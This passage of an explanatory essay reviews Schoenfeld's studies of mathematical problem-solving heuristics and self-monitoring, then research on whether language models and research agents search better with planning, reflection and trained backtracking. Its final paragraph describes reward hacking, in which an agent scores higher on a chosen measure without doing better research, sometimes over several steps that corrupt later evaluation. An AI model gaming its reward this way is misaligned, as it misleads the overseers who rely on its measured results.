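A student who has heard only "look at special cases" could easily try the wrong kind of special case on the second problem and conclude that the advice is useless. Schoenfeld thought he could find a dozen more strategies under this one heading. He explains in *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice* (Schoenfeld, 2013) that the same is true of the advice to solve an easier related problem, since there are at least a dozen ways to make a problem easier. Pólya's name for the strategy therefore covers a family of strategies.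 Schoenfeld's remedy was to split each family into its individual strategies and teach them one at a time.

The narrower strategies are easier to use, but there are many more of them. Suppose there are twelve families of twelve strategies each, and a student needs four minutes to see whether a strategy suits a problem. Checking all 144 would take nearly ten hours. However, the narrower strategies come with cues, such as a whole number n in the question or a sequence built from its own earlier terms. A strategy with a cue is much like one of Soar's control rules, and a student who notices the cue can skip the rest of the list.

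### Seven students and five strategies

Schoenfeld (1979), in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, tested whether students need to hear the strategies named or can pick them up from examples. The subjects were seven science and mathematics students in the later years of their degrees at Berkeley. He chose four at random to learn five strategies:

- draw a diagram
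- if the problem contains a whole number n, calculate the first few cases and look for a pattern
- consider a proof by contradiction, which assumes that the claim is false and shows that this can't be right
- try a similar problem with fewer variables
- set subgoals

Over two weeks, all seven students worked on the same 20 practice problems, spending up to 15 minutes on each, and then studied the same solutions on paper and on tape. The strategy group also saw notes beside each solution that pointed out where a strategy was used. This group practised one strategy per session, whereas the other three students worked through the problems in mixed order. Before and after the training, every student took a test of five problems, with 20 minutes for each problem.

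| Student | Learned the strategies | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | No | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | No | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | Yes | 0 | 2 |

Everyone in the strategy group improved by at least two problems, and nobody else improved by more than one. If the training made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance of those four students having the four largest gains. That is a respectable result for such a small experiment, although two of the four finished with the same score as two of the students without training.

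Schoenfeld had the students think aloud, and the recordings are more informative than the scores. One problem in the second test was to prove that, for any positive numbers p, q, r and s,

(p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1) / pqrs ≥ 16

With one variable this becomes (x² + 1)/x ≥ 2, which is true because (x − 1)² is never negative. Multiplying four such inequalities gives a lower bound of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Two of the three students without training started on the algebra with all four variables and were still working on it after 15 minutes. The third saw the one-variable version within seconds but didn't quite finish the proof. She had worked out the strategy herself after noticing that the solutions to practice problems with many variables began with one or two.

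Three of the four students in the strategy group solved the problem. Student 5 went down the list of strategies, rejected the first three and stopped at fewer variables. Student 6 ignored the list, although it was in front of her, and started on the algebra. Every five minutes during the test, Schoenfeld told the students to stop, look over their work and decide whether to carry on in the same direction, and he told the strategy group to look at the list as well. The first of these reminders prompted Student 6 to pick the right strategy, and she solved the problem soon afterwards.

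A similar thing happened on a problem about how many solutions two equations have for different values of *a*. One student was well into an incorrect calculation when the reminder came, said "Oh, sure: draw a diagram", and solved the problem easily. The equations describe a circle and a pair of crossed lines, so the answer is the number of points where they meet.

According to Schoenfeld, the strategy group would have left several problems unsolved without the reminders. But the reminders did little for students who had no alternative in mind. The two students who kept going with their algebra had also heard three times that they might be on the wrong track.

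In another problem, students had to find the number of subsets of a set with n elements. All four students in the strategy group solved it, while none of the others solved it or even tried small values of n. The others could later quote some of the practice problems almost word for word, so forgetting does not explain their failure.

The test made choosing a strategy easier than it usually is. Schoenfeld had picked the problems to suit the five strategies, so a student who went down the list was almost sure to reach one that worked. The students' task was closer to SATzilla's choice among seven solvers than to open-ended search.

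Two of the strategies, proof by contradiction and setting subgoals, also showed no clear benefit. Setting subgoals is the strategy most like task decomposition. Its test problem was to prove that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by six, which splits neatly into showing that one of the numbers is a multiple of three and at least one is even. Schoenfeld concluded that "subgoals" was a convenient name for a class of different skills, and that hoping to teach them with a handful of practice problems had been "at best naive".

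### Twenty minutes in the wrong direction

Student 6 knew the strategy she needed and had it in writing, yet didn't think to use it. Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, found the same thing when he compared students with experienced mathematicians. One problem was to prove that if 2ⁿ − 1 is prime, then n is prime. A typical expert said at once that the proof had to be by contradiction. If n is not prime, then 2ⁿ − 1 has a factor that is easy to find. For example, 6 is 2 × 3, and 2⁶ − 1 = 63 is divisible by 2³ − 1 = 7. Many students had no idea where to begin. After seeing solutions to problems like this one, many said they had met the strategy before but hadn't thought to use it.

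Schoenfeld called the missing ability "control", which covers choosing an approach, tracking its progress, and giving it up when it isn't working. To study it, he recorded people solving unfamiliar problems and divided each recording into stretches of reading, analysing, exploring, planning, carrying out a plan and checking. His *Episodes and Executive Decisions in Mathematical Problem Solving* (1981) had introduced a framework for analysing such recordings.

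In one typical recording, two students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and pursued it for the full 20 minutes, despite clear signs that it wasn't working. When asked at the end how the approach would have helped, they couldn't say. Slides titled *Learning to Think Mathematically* describe a case in which students had to find the largest triangle with its corners on a given circle. They correctly guessed that all three sides should be equal, then spent their time calculating the area of that triangle.

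The area of the equilateral triangle doesn't by itself show that every other triangle is smaller. A better approach is to keep two corners fixed and move the third. The area is largest when the third corner is as far as possible from the line through the other two, which makes two of the sides equal. Any triangle with unequal sides can therefore be made larger, so only the equilateral one can be the largest. The students probably knew enough geometry to follow this, and they had already guessed the answer. They needed to notice that their calculation wasn't leading to a proof.

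In the 1992 review, Schoenfeld reports that in about 60% of the attempts in his collection of more than 100 videotapes of college and high school students, the students made a quick decision and never reconsidered it.

He contrasts them with a mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem. The mathematician spent more than half of the time trying to understand the problem and kept commenting on his own progress. At one point he said he didn't know where to start, and analysed the problem for two more minutes. At another he noticed that he needed only one particular technique to finish. He had plenty of bad ideas but dropped them early, and he solved the problem, which most students did not.

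Schoenfeld notes that this mathematician could initially recall fewer of the relevant facts than most of the students could. This is some evidence that control matters separately from knowledge, but it is a single case, and the mathematician also had years of experience to help him judge whether an idea was promising. The OECD repeats a more general criticism that studies comparing experts with novices use tasks that do not closely resemble the experts' real work.

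### Three questions, all term

Schoenfeld tried to teach control in his college courses on problem solving. Students spent about a third of the class time working in small groups while he walked around the room, and at any moment he might ask them three things:

- What exactly are you doing? He wanted a precise description.
- Why are you doing it? The answer had to explain how the step fitted into a solution.
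- How does it help you? The students had to say what they would do with the result once they had it.

At first the students had no answers. When they realised he was going to keep asking, they began discussing the answers among themselves before he came round, and by the end of the term this had become a habit. Schoenfeld warns that the change takes most of a semester.

After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts followed the pattern of choosing quickly and never reconsidering, and the students solved more problems. In one recording, two students started from an unfounded assumption and noticed this within a few minutes. Their second approach was also bad and led to eight and a half minutes of complicated calculation. Then one of them said they weren't getting anywhere and should start again, and they soon found a solution.

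These students were still poor at choosing an approach, but they had become more willing to abandon one, and that alone can make a large difference. Suppose a student has 20 minutes and four approaches that look equally good, but only one works, and it takes eight minutes. A student who picks an approach and sticks to it succeeds 25% of the time. A student who is no better at answering "Which approach looks promising?" before starting, but can tell after five minutes that an approach is hopeless, has time for two failures and a success, and so succeeds 75% of the time.

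The rule only works if five minutes is long enough to tell. Students can also give up too soon. Schoenfeld found that students who had only ever done short exercises came to believe that every problem takes five minutes or less, so they stopped working on problems they might have solved.

The figures are weaker evidence about the three questions than they seem. Schoenfeld designed the course, taught it and analysed the recordings, and the course covered heuristics as well as control. The fall from 60% to under 20% also lacks a comparison group, and the 60% figure comes from a collection that includes high school students, so part of the fall may be due to differences between the students. The 1979 experiment had a proper comparison group but only seven people.

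Lester, Garofalo and Kroll tried something similar with two classes of seventh graders, as Schoenfeld describes in the same review. The teaching on control took 16.1 hours over 12 weeks, or about a third of the mathematics lessons. The teacher monitored the pupils' progress, talked about good habits and demonstrated them. The researchers concluded that control develops along with understanding of the mathematics, and that teaching it works best within a particular subject. They also found that these roles were hard to keep up when pupils were struggling with the basic material.

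### The objection that only knowledge helps

In *Teaching general problem solving does not lead to mathematical skills or knowledge*, Sweller, Clark and Kirschner (2010) argue that there are no separate, general strategies for people to learn. They argue that skill in mathematics consists of a very large store of knowledge about particular kinds of problem.

Their main evidence comes from chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to set it up from memory. Masters placed about 70% of the pieces correctly and weekend players about 30%. When later researchers repeated the experiment with pieces in random positions, both groups managed about 30%. So the masters did better because they had learned to recognise tens of thousands of positions, along with the best moves in each, not because they had better memories in general.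 Sweller and colleagues attribute the masters' strength at chess to this knowledge.

On this view, a person who seems good at deciding what to try next is mostly recognising what kind of problem it is, as an experienced mathematician recognises Pell's equation in the puzzle about the street of houses. Recognition can be quick. In a study by Hinsley, Hayes and Simon, which Schoenfeld also cites, one person heard only the words "a river steamer" and predicted that the problem would compare the times for travelling upstream and downstream.

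Sweller and colleagues accept that people facing an unfamiliar problem use a general method, comparing where they are with where they want to be and looking for a step that reduces the difference. But they say everyone does this automatically, so there is nothing to teach. In Tes, an education magazine, Sweller writes that people have evolved to pick up general problem-solving strategies without lessons, just as they learn to recognise faces. He and his co-authors recommend worked examples, which show each step of a solution, and cite randomised experiments in which beginners learned more from studying these than from solving the same problems themselves. They say no comparable body of experiments supports teaching general strategies.

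The argument dates back to at least 1989, when Owen and Sweller wrote that students failed to apply what they knew to new problems because they had gaps in their knowledge and too little practice with the rules. *The Case for Instruction in the Use of General Problem-Solving Strategies* is a reply to them.

Schoenfeld answered the 2010 article on a mailing list, and Hake (2010) quotes his remarks in *Latest Doceamus against inquiry-based learning*. Schoenfeld called "general problem solving" a straw man. He said that there are techniques of mathematical problem solving and plenty of evidence that students can learn them, so it makes no sense to treat them as the opposite of mathematical knowledge.

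His own 1979 experiment bears directly on the dispute because both groups studied the same 20 worked solutions. The three students who saw only the solutions remembered them well but didn't try small values of n when a new problem called for it, while the four who also saw the strategy named did. Twenty worked examples were therefore not enough for those three, and naming the strategy seems to have helped the others. Sweller and colleagues can fairly reply that one experiment with seven people is not a body of research.

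The two sides are closer than they seem. The 2010 article says that students acquire skill by learning a large number of specific strategies for particular kinds of problem. These are much like what Schoenfeld got when he broke down Pólya's heuristics. "If the problem contains a whole number n, try the first few cases" is knowledge about a type of problem, and Schoenfeld now counts heuristics as part of what a person knows. Loughborough University's *Teaching mathematical problem solving in the school curriculum* (2023) also takes a middle position, proposing that specific tactics be taught with a range of problems so that students see which problems each tactic helps solve, which it doesn't, and why.

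Control is harder to fit into this agreement. Schoenfeld's three questions don't mention mathematics, and he could ask them of a group working on any problem. The evidence from chess doesn't count against them, because recognising a position is a way to choose a move, not to notice after eight minutes of calculation that it is pointless.

### Who the questions help

In all of these studies, the questions worked by getting people to use mathematics they already knew. Student 6 could prove the one-variable inequality, and a reminder that contained no part of the proof got her to try it. For her, deciding what to try was much easier than the problem had seemed, so strategy questions are not always as hard as the original problem, at least for problems like this one.

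Changing the wording of a question can also bring out knowledge that people have failed to use. Schoenfeld describes an experiment in which Clement, Lochhead and Soloway asked 17 professional engineers to write an equation for the statement that, for every four people who bought sandwiches, five bought hamburgers. Only nine got it right. A common mistake in such problems is to swap the two numbers. The next day, the researchers gave the engineers a similar statement about drinks and asked for a computer program that would calculate one number from the other. All 17 succeeded. They may have benefited from a second attempt, but they had not discussed the first problem in between.

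None of this helps someone who lacks the mathematics. Schoenfeld set that problem aside at the start because he saw no way to give students experience early or to make up for the lack of it. A person who has never seen proof by contradiction can answer all three of his questions and still have nothing else to try. This supports the distinction between a hard question and missing knowledge. The workers in Yudkowsky's example, who know only arithmetic, would get little from being asked how their work was helping.

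The person asking the questions needs to know very little, which is encouraging for a group of workers with 15 minutes each. Schoenfeld's students needed most of a semester to get into the habit of questioning themselves, but a group could have a second worker ask the same three questions about every piece of work. The person answering needs to know more. The two students who gave up their calculation after eight and a half minutes had done it themselves and could see that they were making no progress, whereas a worker who has just taken over has only the notes.

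People in these studies also worked under unusually favorable conditions. Schoenfeld acknowledges that he chose the tasks, that the goals never changed, and that each session was short. Every problem had a solution that somebody already knew. A mathematician in the third month of a new project may have no good answer to "How does it help you?" even if the project will succeed.

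## Whether language models search better when they plan and reflect

A teacher can try an experiment like Schoenfeld's on only a few students at a time, but a researcher can give a language model the same problem hundreds of times, add or remove a single question, and count the correct answers.

The question can come at different points. A model can plan before it starts. After a failed attempt, it can use external feedback (information about success from outside the solver, such as a test result) to reflect on what went wrong. It can also review its answer without any new information.

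Planning and reflection take extra computation, which could instead be used for repeated sampling, where the model starts afresh each time. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, and a checker can recognise a correct solution. Five attempts then include a success 67% of the time. If planning takes as much computation as four attempts, the one attempt that follows must succeed more than 67% of the time to beat repeated sampling. Many early studies compared their method with a single attempt, which is much easier to beat.

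### Searching over plans

*Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) had a model write a list of steps before it wrote a program. The model solved up to 25.4% more problems on the first try than when it wrote the program directly.

Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, asked for many plans instead of one. Their method, PlanSearch, handles a programming problem in four steps:

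1. The model writes three to six observations about the problem, some of which may be wrong.
2. PlanSearch forms every combination of up to two observations, including the empty one, and the model derives new observations from each combination.
3. PlanSearch combines the new observations in the same way. For each combination the model writes a plan in ordinary language, and then another plan on the assumption that the first is wrong.
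4. The model turns every plan into a program.

With four observations each time, there are 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 combinations in the second step and 11 × 11 = 121 in the third, which makes 242 programs. These are the percentages of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, where a problem counts as solved if any of the attempts passes all the tests:

| Model | 1 direct attempt | 200 direct attempts | 200 attempts with PlanSearch |
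|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

The last two columns have equal numbers of attempts but unequal computation. A direct attempt took about 244 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and an attempt with PlanSearch took about 1,428. With the tokens used for 200 PlanSearch attempts, a model could make about 1,170 direct ones. When Wang, Cassano and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens, PlanSearch did better only above about 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for 41 direct attempts or seven planned ones. For several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these problems, PlanSearch also made a single attempt less likely to succeed, because it spreads the attempts over more ideas.

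So planning did help these models on an equal budget, if the budget was large enough, and the reason seems to be that it made their attempts more varied. A model that starts over 200 times tends to keep writing nearly the same wrong program, and the gain from extra attempts closely followed how much the ideas behind the programs differed.

PlanSearch carries out all of its plans and uses tests to choose among the resulting programs, much as the group estimating dimes in a bathtub carried out all five approaches. Without tests, somebody would have to pick one program out of hundreds. Even a few tests help a great deal. Contest problems come with some public examples, and after discarding programs that failed those, PlanSearch with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 77.1% of the problems within 20 submissions each.

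Two smaller experiments in the same paper address more directly how much of a problem's difficulty lies in choosing the approach. In one, a model summarised the idea behind each correct program it was shown. Giving GPT-4o-mini such a summary raised its success rate significantly, even when the summary was only ten tokens long. In the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote five ideas for each of 75 problems and then 25 programs for each idea. The programs for a given idea tended to nearly all work or nearly all fail.

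For these problems, most of the difficulty was in finding the right idea rather than writing the program. This is the opposite of R1-Soar, where two added rules about what to do next saved most of the work. The result fits the critics' view that a strategy question can contain most of a problem's difficulty. But the 75 problems exclude any that GPT-4o-mini always or never solved, and a ten-token hint, about the length of "Use Pell's equation", is a lot of help when it comes from someone who has seen the answer.

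The result dated quickly, as the o1-mini row shows. OpenAI had trained this model to reason at length before answering, and PlanSearch improved on 200 direct attempts by only half a percentage point. Wang, Cassano and colleagues suggest that adding one search method to another brings diminishing returns, and that a test on which a model already scores over 90% leaves little room for improvement. Both explanations are probably true, but only the first would apply to harder problems.

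### Learning from a failed attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop built around the question "What has failed?" A model attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently, then tries again with the note in its context. It keeps at most the last three notes.

In one task, set in a simulated house described in text, the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, went to desk 2, and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. The model then wrote in a note that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, it went to desk 1, again took the mug first, and switched on the lamp. The model was wrong about why it had failed, but the note worked because it recorded where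 the lamp was.

With notes like this, the model completed 130 of 134 household tasks within 12 rounds. A model that wrote no notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points behind. This is one of the fairer comparisons in the early work, since both models could restart equally often. The version that did best used crude feedback, making the model start again if it repeated an action more than three times with the same result or took more than 30 actions.

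For programming, the model wrote its own tests and a computer ran them. Shinn and colleagues took the approach apart on 50 hard problems in the language Rust:

| Ran its own tests | Wrote a reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30 |
| No | Yes | 26 |
| Yes | No | 30 |
| Yes | Yes | 34 |

Reflection helped when the model had test results and did harm when it didn't, because the model couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept changing it. Test results without reflection didn't help. The gain and the loss were each four problems out of 50, so both could easily be chance.

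Bad feedback can also be worse than none. On one set of Python problems, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. On another, it lowered the score from 80% to 77%. Programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong 1.4% of the time on the first set and 16.3% of the time on the second, so Reflexion often stopped too early on the second set. Both comparisons were with a single attempt, and a fairer baseline would have been to write several independent programs, run the same tests on all of them and submit one that passed.

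The failure most relevant to open-ended search was on a simulated shopping website, where the model had to find products matching customers' requests. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the model wasn't improving and its notes weren't helping. They concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks that need a lot of variety and exploration. The model could see its possible actions in the simulated house, but on the website it had to think of a different search query, and knowing that the last one had failed wasn't enough to come up with a better one.

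### Looking again without new information

Some of the early successes of reflection had a hidden source of feedback. In one of Reflexion's experiments, on questions about Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the correct one and the model reflected only on those that were wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what happens without that comparison. A model answered a question, looked for problems with its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. These are the percentages of correct answers:

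| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, wrong answers only | Revised, not told which were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Random guessing could explain most or all of the improvement in the middle column. The common-sense questions have five options each, and GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of them wrong. Two random guesses among the four remaining options would correct half of those answers on average, raising the score to 87.9%. That is close to the 89.7% it reached, supposedly by examining its mistakes.

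When the models reviewed their answers without being told which were wrong, they changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. Rewording the request to review didn't help. Huang and colleagues also tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised each other's answers to the mathematics questions. After nine responses, the debate got 83.0% of the questions right, while taking the most common answer from nine independent responses got 88.2% right.

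Huang and colleagues traced another apparent success to unclear instructions. In an earlier experiment, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The instructions didn't clearly say that it must use all of them, and it did much better after a review that pointed out the missing ones. When they added "all" to the original instructions, the model used 81.8% of the words on its first try, and reviewing the text lowered this to 75.1%.

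*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same faults across the field. Studies that reported success had often used the correct answers to decide when to stop, given weak instructions for the first attempt, or left out a comparison with another method with the same computing budget. The paper found no earlier study showing that a model could correct itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Models made good use of reliable feedback but couldn't produce it themselves. One exception was naming politicians born in New York, because a model can check each name separately, which is easier than writing the list.

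This is a problem for a group of workers who each have only a model's habits and a page of notes. "What has failed?" is supposed to be the most basic of the strategy questions, but the models of 2023 could not answer it about their own work on school mathematics. However, Kamoi and colleagues found that training on large sets of examples, often more than 100,000, could teach models to correct themselves.

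### What training changed

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to train models to reason. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied what such training needs to work. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

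Qwen and Llama, two small models of the same size, started at a similar low level, but after identical training Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues noticed that Qwen already had some useful habits, especially checking its results and backtracking (dropping an approach that isn't working), while Llama hardly had them. So before the main training, they briefly trained Llama on examples of those habits and two others, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better.

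Llama did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. But it stayed at 30–35% when examples of the same length were filled with meaningless text, so having more room to write didn't explain the improvement. Much like Schoenfeld's students, Llama had lacked the habit of stopping to check and changing course.

The training strengthened checking and backtracking, but it weakened subgoal setting and working backwards. This is weak evidence against the idea that splitting a problem is the natural way to search. The result may have more to do with Countdown, where a player can quickly try many combinations and a subgoal such as "make 8, then multiply by 4" is useful only to someone who has nearly finished. Subgoal setting and working backwards each survived the training when the examples paired them with only backtracking. Schoenfeld's students also gained little from a lesson on subgoals.

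Huang and colleagues' result therefore no longer holds for language models in general. A trained model can usefully question its own work partway through an answer without being told whether it is right. It still depends on external feedback, but gets it during training, when a program marks its answers to thousands of games. This resembles Saunders's proposal for searching strings, in which a model learns from finished searches which branches are worth entering. The old result probably still holds for tasks where nobody has been able to mark the answers.

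Training can also produce a model that abandons approaches too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on difficult mathematics and science questions. On average, wrong answers were 225% longer than right ones and contained 418% more changes of approach. In one case, QwQ started on a sound method, dropped it after 411 tokens, went through 24 more ideas, and then guessed.

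Harder problems would produce longer answers and more changes of approach even if changing approach did no harm. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore had other models judge whether each abandoned idea could have led to the solution, and reported that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one that could. This figure is shaky because, in a test, the judges accepted about 18% of the bad ideas. At that rate, an answer with ten ideas, all bad, would have an 87% chance of being judged to contain a good one, if the judges' errors were independent.

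Their experiment is more convincing. They made words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each new idea and changed nothing else. On 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high school students, QwQ's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. Taking the most common of four ordinary answers gave 43.7%, so discouraging the model from switching helped about as much as quadrupling the computation. DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model, improved only from 73.8% to 74.8%. Both models are now far behind the best, and these results are not evidence that current models have the same fault.

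When Wang, Liu and colleagues instead asked DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway, its score fell slightly, to 72.4%. Schoenfeld's students had the opposite fault, and his reminders to reconsider every five minutes seemed to help them, but the same reminders might have made QwQ worse. Neither persistence nor flexibility is good advice in general, because the solver needs to know whether its current approach is failing, which requires a value estimate.

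### Choosing a branch and growing one

With agents that do machine-learning research, researchers can study the choice of a branch separately from the work done on it. Toledo, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe such an agent as a search policy plus a set of operators. An operator changes a candidate solution, for example by fixing an error or trying an improvement. The search policy repeatedly selects the candidate to work on next, and that choice is a strategy question.

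Toledo and colleagues tried different policies and operators on MLE-bench, where agents enter past competitions from the website Kaggle and can win medals. They compared a greedy policy, which always works on the best candidate so far, with an evolutionary method and Monte Carlo tree search, which also spends some effort on candidates that look worse but have had less attention. *ScienceFlow* (2026) notes in a review of this work that the alternatives to the greedy policy made little difference with the operators of an earlier agent, AIDE. On a smaller version of the benchmark, new operators combined with a suitable policy raised the share of competitions in which the agent won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%.

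If all the branches lead to the same few mediocre changes, the agent's choice of branch hardly matters. Soar had the corresponding problem when no rule proposed an operator.

The review also notes that agents score their candidates on practice data, while the competition ranks them on other data, so a candidate that does well in practice by luck can misdirect the search. More searching makes this worse. If 100 equally good candidates have practice scores with a typical random error of one point, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 points too high. With 1,000 candidates, it will be about 3.2 points too high.

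Findings about search policies have changed from one study to the next. *FML-bench* (2025) tested agents on eight machine-learning research problems and found that the agents that explored broadly did better. A larger study under the same name, *FML-bench* (2026), gave six agents the same tools on 18 tasks, so that only their strategies differed. A simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search, and both were well ahead of the other four. Variety among the solutions no longer had a significant association with success, and neither did the amount of computation.

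The newer study is the better guide because it separates an agent's strategy from the rest of the agent. The researchers propose that greedy search tends to do well where many changes bring an improvement, and broader search where few do. An agent that started greedily and explored more widely once it stopped improving beat all six others. Schoenfeld gave his students almost the same advice, to carry on while an approach works and look around when it doesn't. But the researchers designed that agent after seeing the others' results, and they claim only initial support for their explanation.

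There is less evidence about adding reflection to a search that already has a good policy. *ExACT* (2024) added it to Monte Carlo tree search for tasks on websites and gained 2.2 percentage points on average. That is much less than Reflexion gained over plain retrying in the simulated house, perhaps because the tree search already avoided many failed branches.

A better model doesn't automatically make up for a poor set of operators. *MARS* (2026) reports that AIDE won medals in 15.6% of its MLE-bench runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% with the newer Gemini 3 Pro, a difference within the margin of error. Other agents on the benchmark's public leaderboard reached 33.3% and 40.0% with the same two models. These agents ran under different conditions and differ from AIDE in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether planning, memory or something else made the difference. But it suggests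 that in early 2026 the structure around a model still mattered for research tasks that take many experiments.

### Four thousand problems and one prompt

In mathematics, a model now needs much less structure around it. In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten unpublished research problems from First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. Staff went back and forth with the model by hand, and OpenAI (2026) later published prompts meant to simulate those exchanges. The company believed that at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct, and withdrew its earlier confidence in a sixth. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls this a "chaotic sprint" and says the company afterwards came to think a simple prompting strategy would be enough.

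OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer, reported new results on ten open problems and put the token cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Without that number, readers can't tell whether it solved ten problems out of ten or ten out of a thousand.

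*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) adds that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of these problems, which mathematicians had left open.

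The model found an approach worth pursuing for each of those 372 problems, and presumably dropped others, without a person guiding each step or asking what it was doing and why. Much of the early work on prompting assumed that a model needs an outside procedure to make it search, an assumption this result makes outdated. The result also weakens the practical case for splitting a search among many small workers, at least where the aim is only to get a proof, because one model that keeps the whole problem in context doesn't have to hand over a log or brief a replacement.

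It is not evidence that strategy questions are useless. A single prompt can contain a lot of advice. OpenAI published the prompt behind one of its proofs, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was meant to get the model to put in the necessary effort. A model trained to reason may also generate its own strategy questions, as the small models playing Countdown learned to do when they checked their work and changed course. In that case, training has moved the questions inside the model, where they are harder for people to inspect. That is a loss for Christiano's purposes, because he wanted people to be able to check the steps.

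The release also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 372 problems the model would have solved with a separate planning stage, or how many more with notes on its failed attempts. The roughly 3,600 problems without progress would make a good test. OpenAI could divide them at random into two halves and spend the same number of tokens on each. The model would start afresh on one half. On the other, it would first use part of the budget to list several approaches, read a summary of what had already failed, and choose what to try next. Only proofs that a computer could check would count. If fresh attempts solved 2% of their half, or 36 problems, and the strategy questions doubled that to 72, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

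## Judging a choice of research direction before its results are in

OpenAI could get a result from that experiment quickly because a computer can check each proof right away. A research group choosing its next direction may wait years for results, and will then learn only about the direction it took.

### The outcome that nobody sees

The value of a choice is the outcome it leads to minus the outcome of the best alternative. Suppose a group rates its results from 0 to 10, chooses direction A over direction B, and gets a 6. If B would have been worth 9, the group lost 3 points by choosing A, and if B would have been worth 2, it gained 4. The group sees only the 6 in either case. Another group may be blamed for a 2 even though all its alternatives were worth 0.

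Researchers who build algorithm selectors can compare each choice with its alternatives by running every algorithm on every instance. In science, rival groups sometimes pursue different directions at once, but they also differ in skill and money. A funder could pick at random between proposals that its reviewers rate equally, then compare the results. The comparison would be fair on average, but it wouldn't show whether any single choice was right.

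Averages need a lot of cases. Suppose directions succeed 10% of the time when a funder chooses them in one way and 15% of the time when it chooses them in another. The better way produces half as many successes again, so the difference is well worth finding. The number of trials needed for each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. A funder that starts 20 projects a year and waits five years for each result would need about 73 years to finish this comparison.

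Bigger differences take far fewer trials to detect. By the same formula, telling 10% from 50% takes about 17 trials of each. A funder can also settle for weaker evidence. If it runs 50 trials of each method and adopts whichever did better, it will pick the better one about 78% of the time. That may be good enough for deciding how to choose next year's projects, but training a model to choose directions probably takes thousands of scored choices.

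### Rewarding what happened

The obvious training signal is the final outcome. Its great advantage is that nobody has to understand why a choice was good. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that no human overseer could have predicted how much the move would help. A program that learns from wins and losses can still discover such moves.

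Unlike Go, research has no exact rules for winning. Somebody has to choose a measure of success, and an agent that learns from it may find ways to score higher without doing better research. AI researchers call this reward hacking. It is hardest to notice when it takes several steps, none of which would be enough alone, because an early step can make the evaluation of a later one unreliable.

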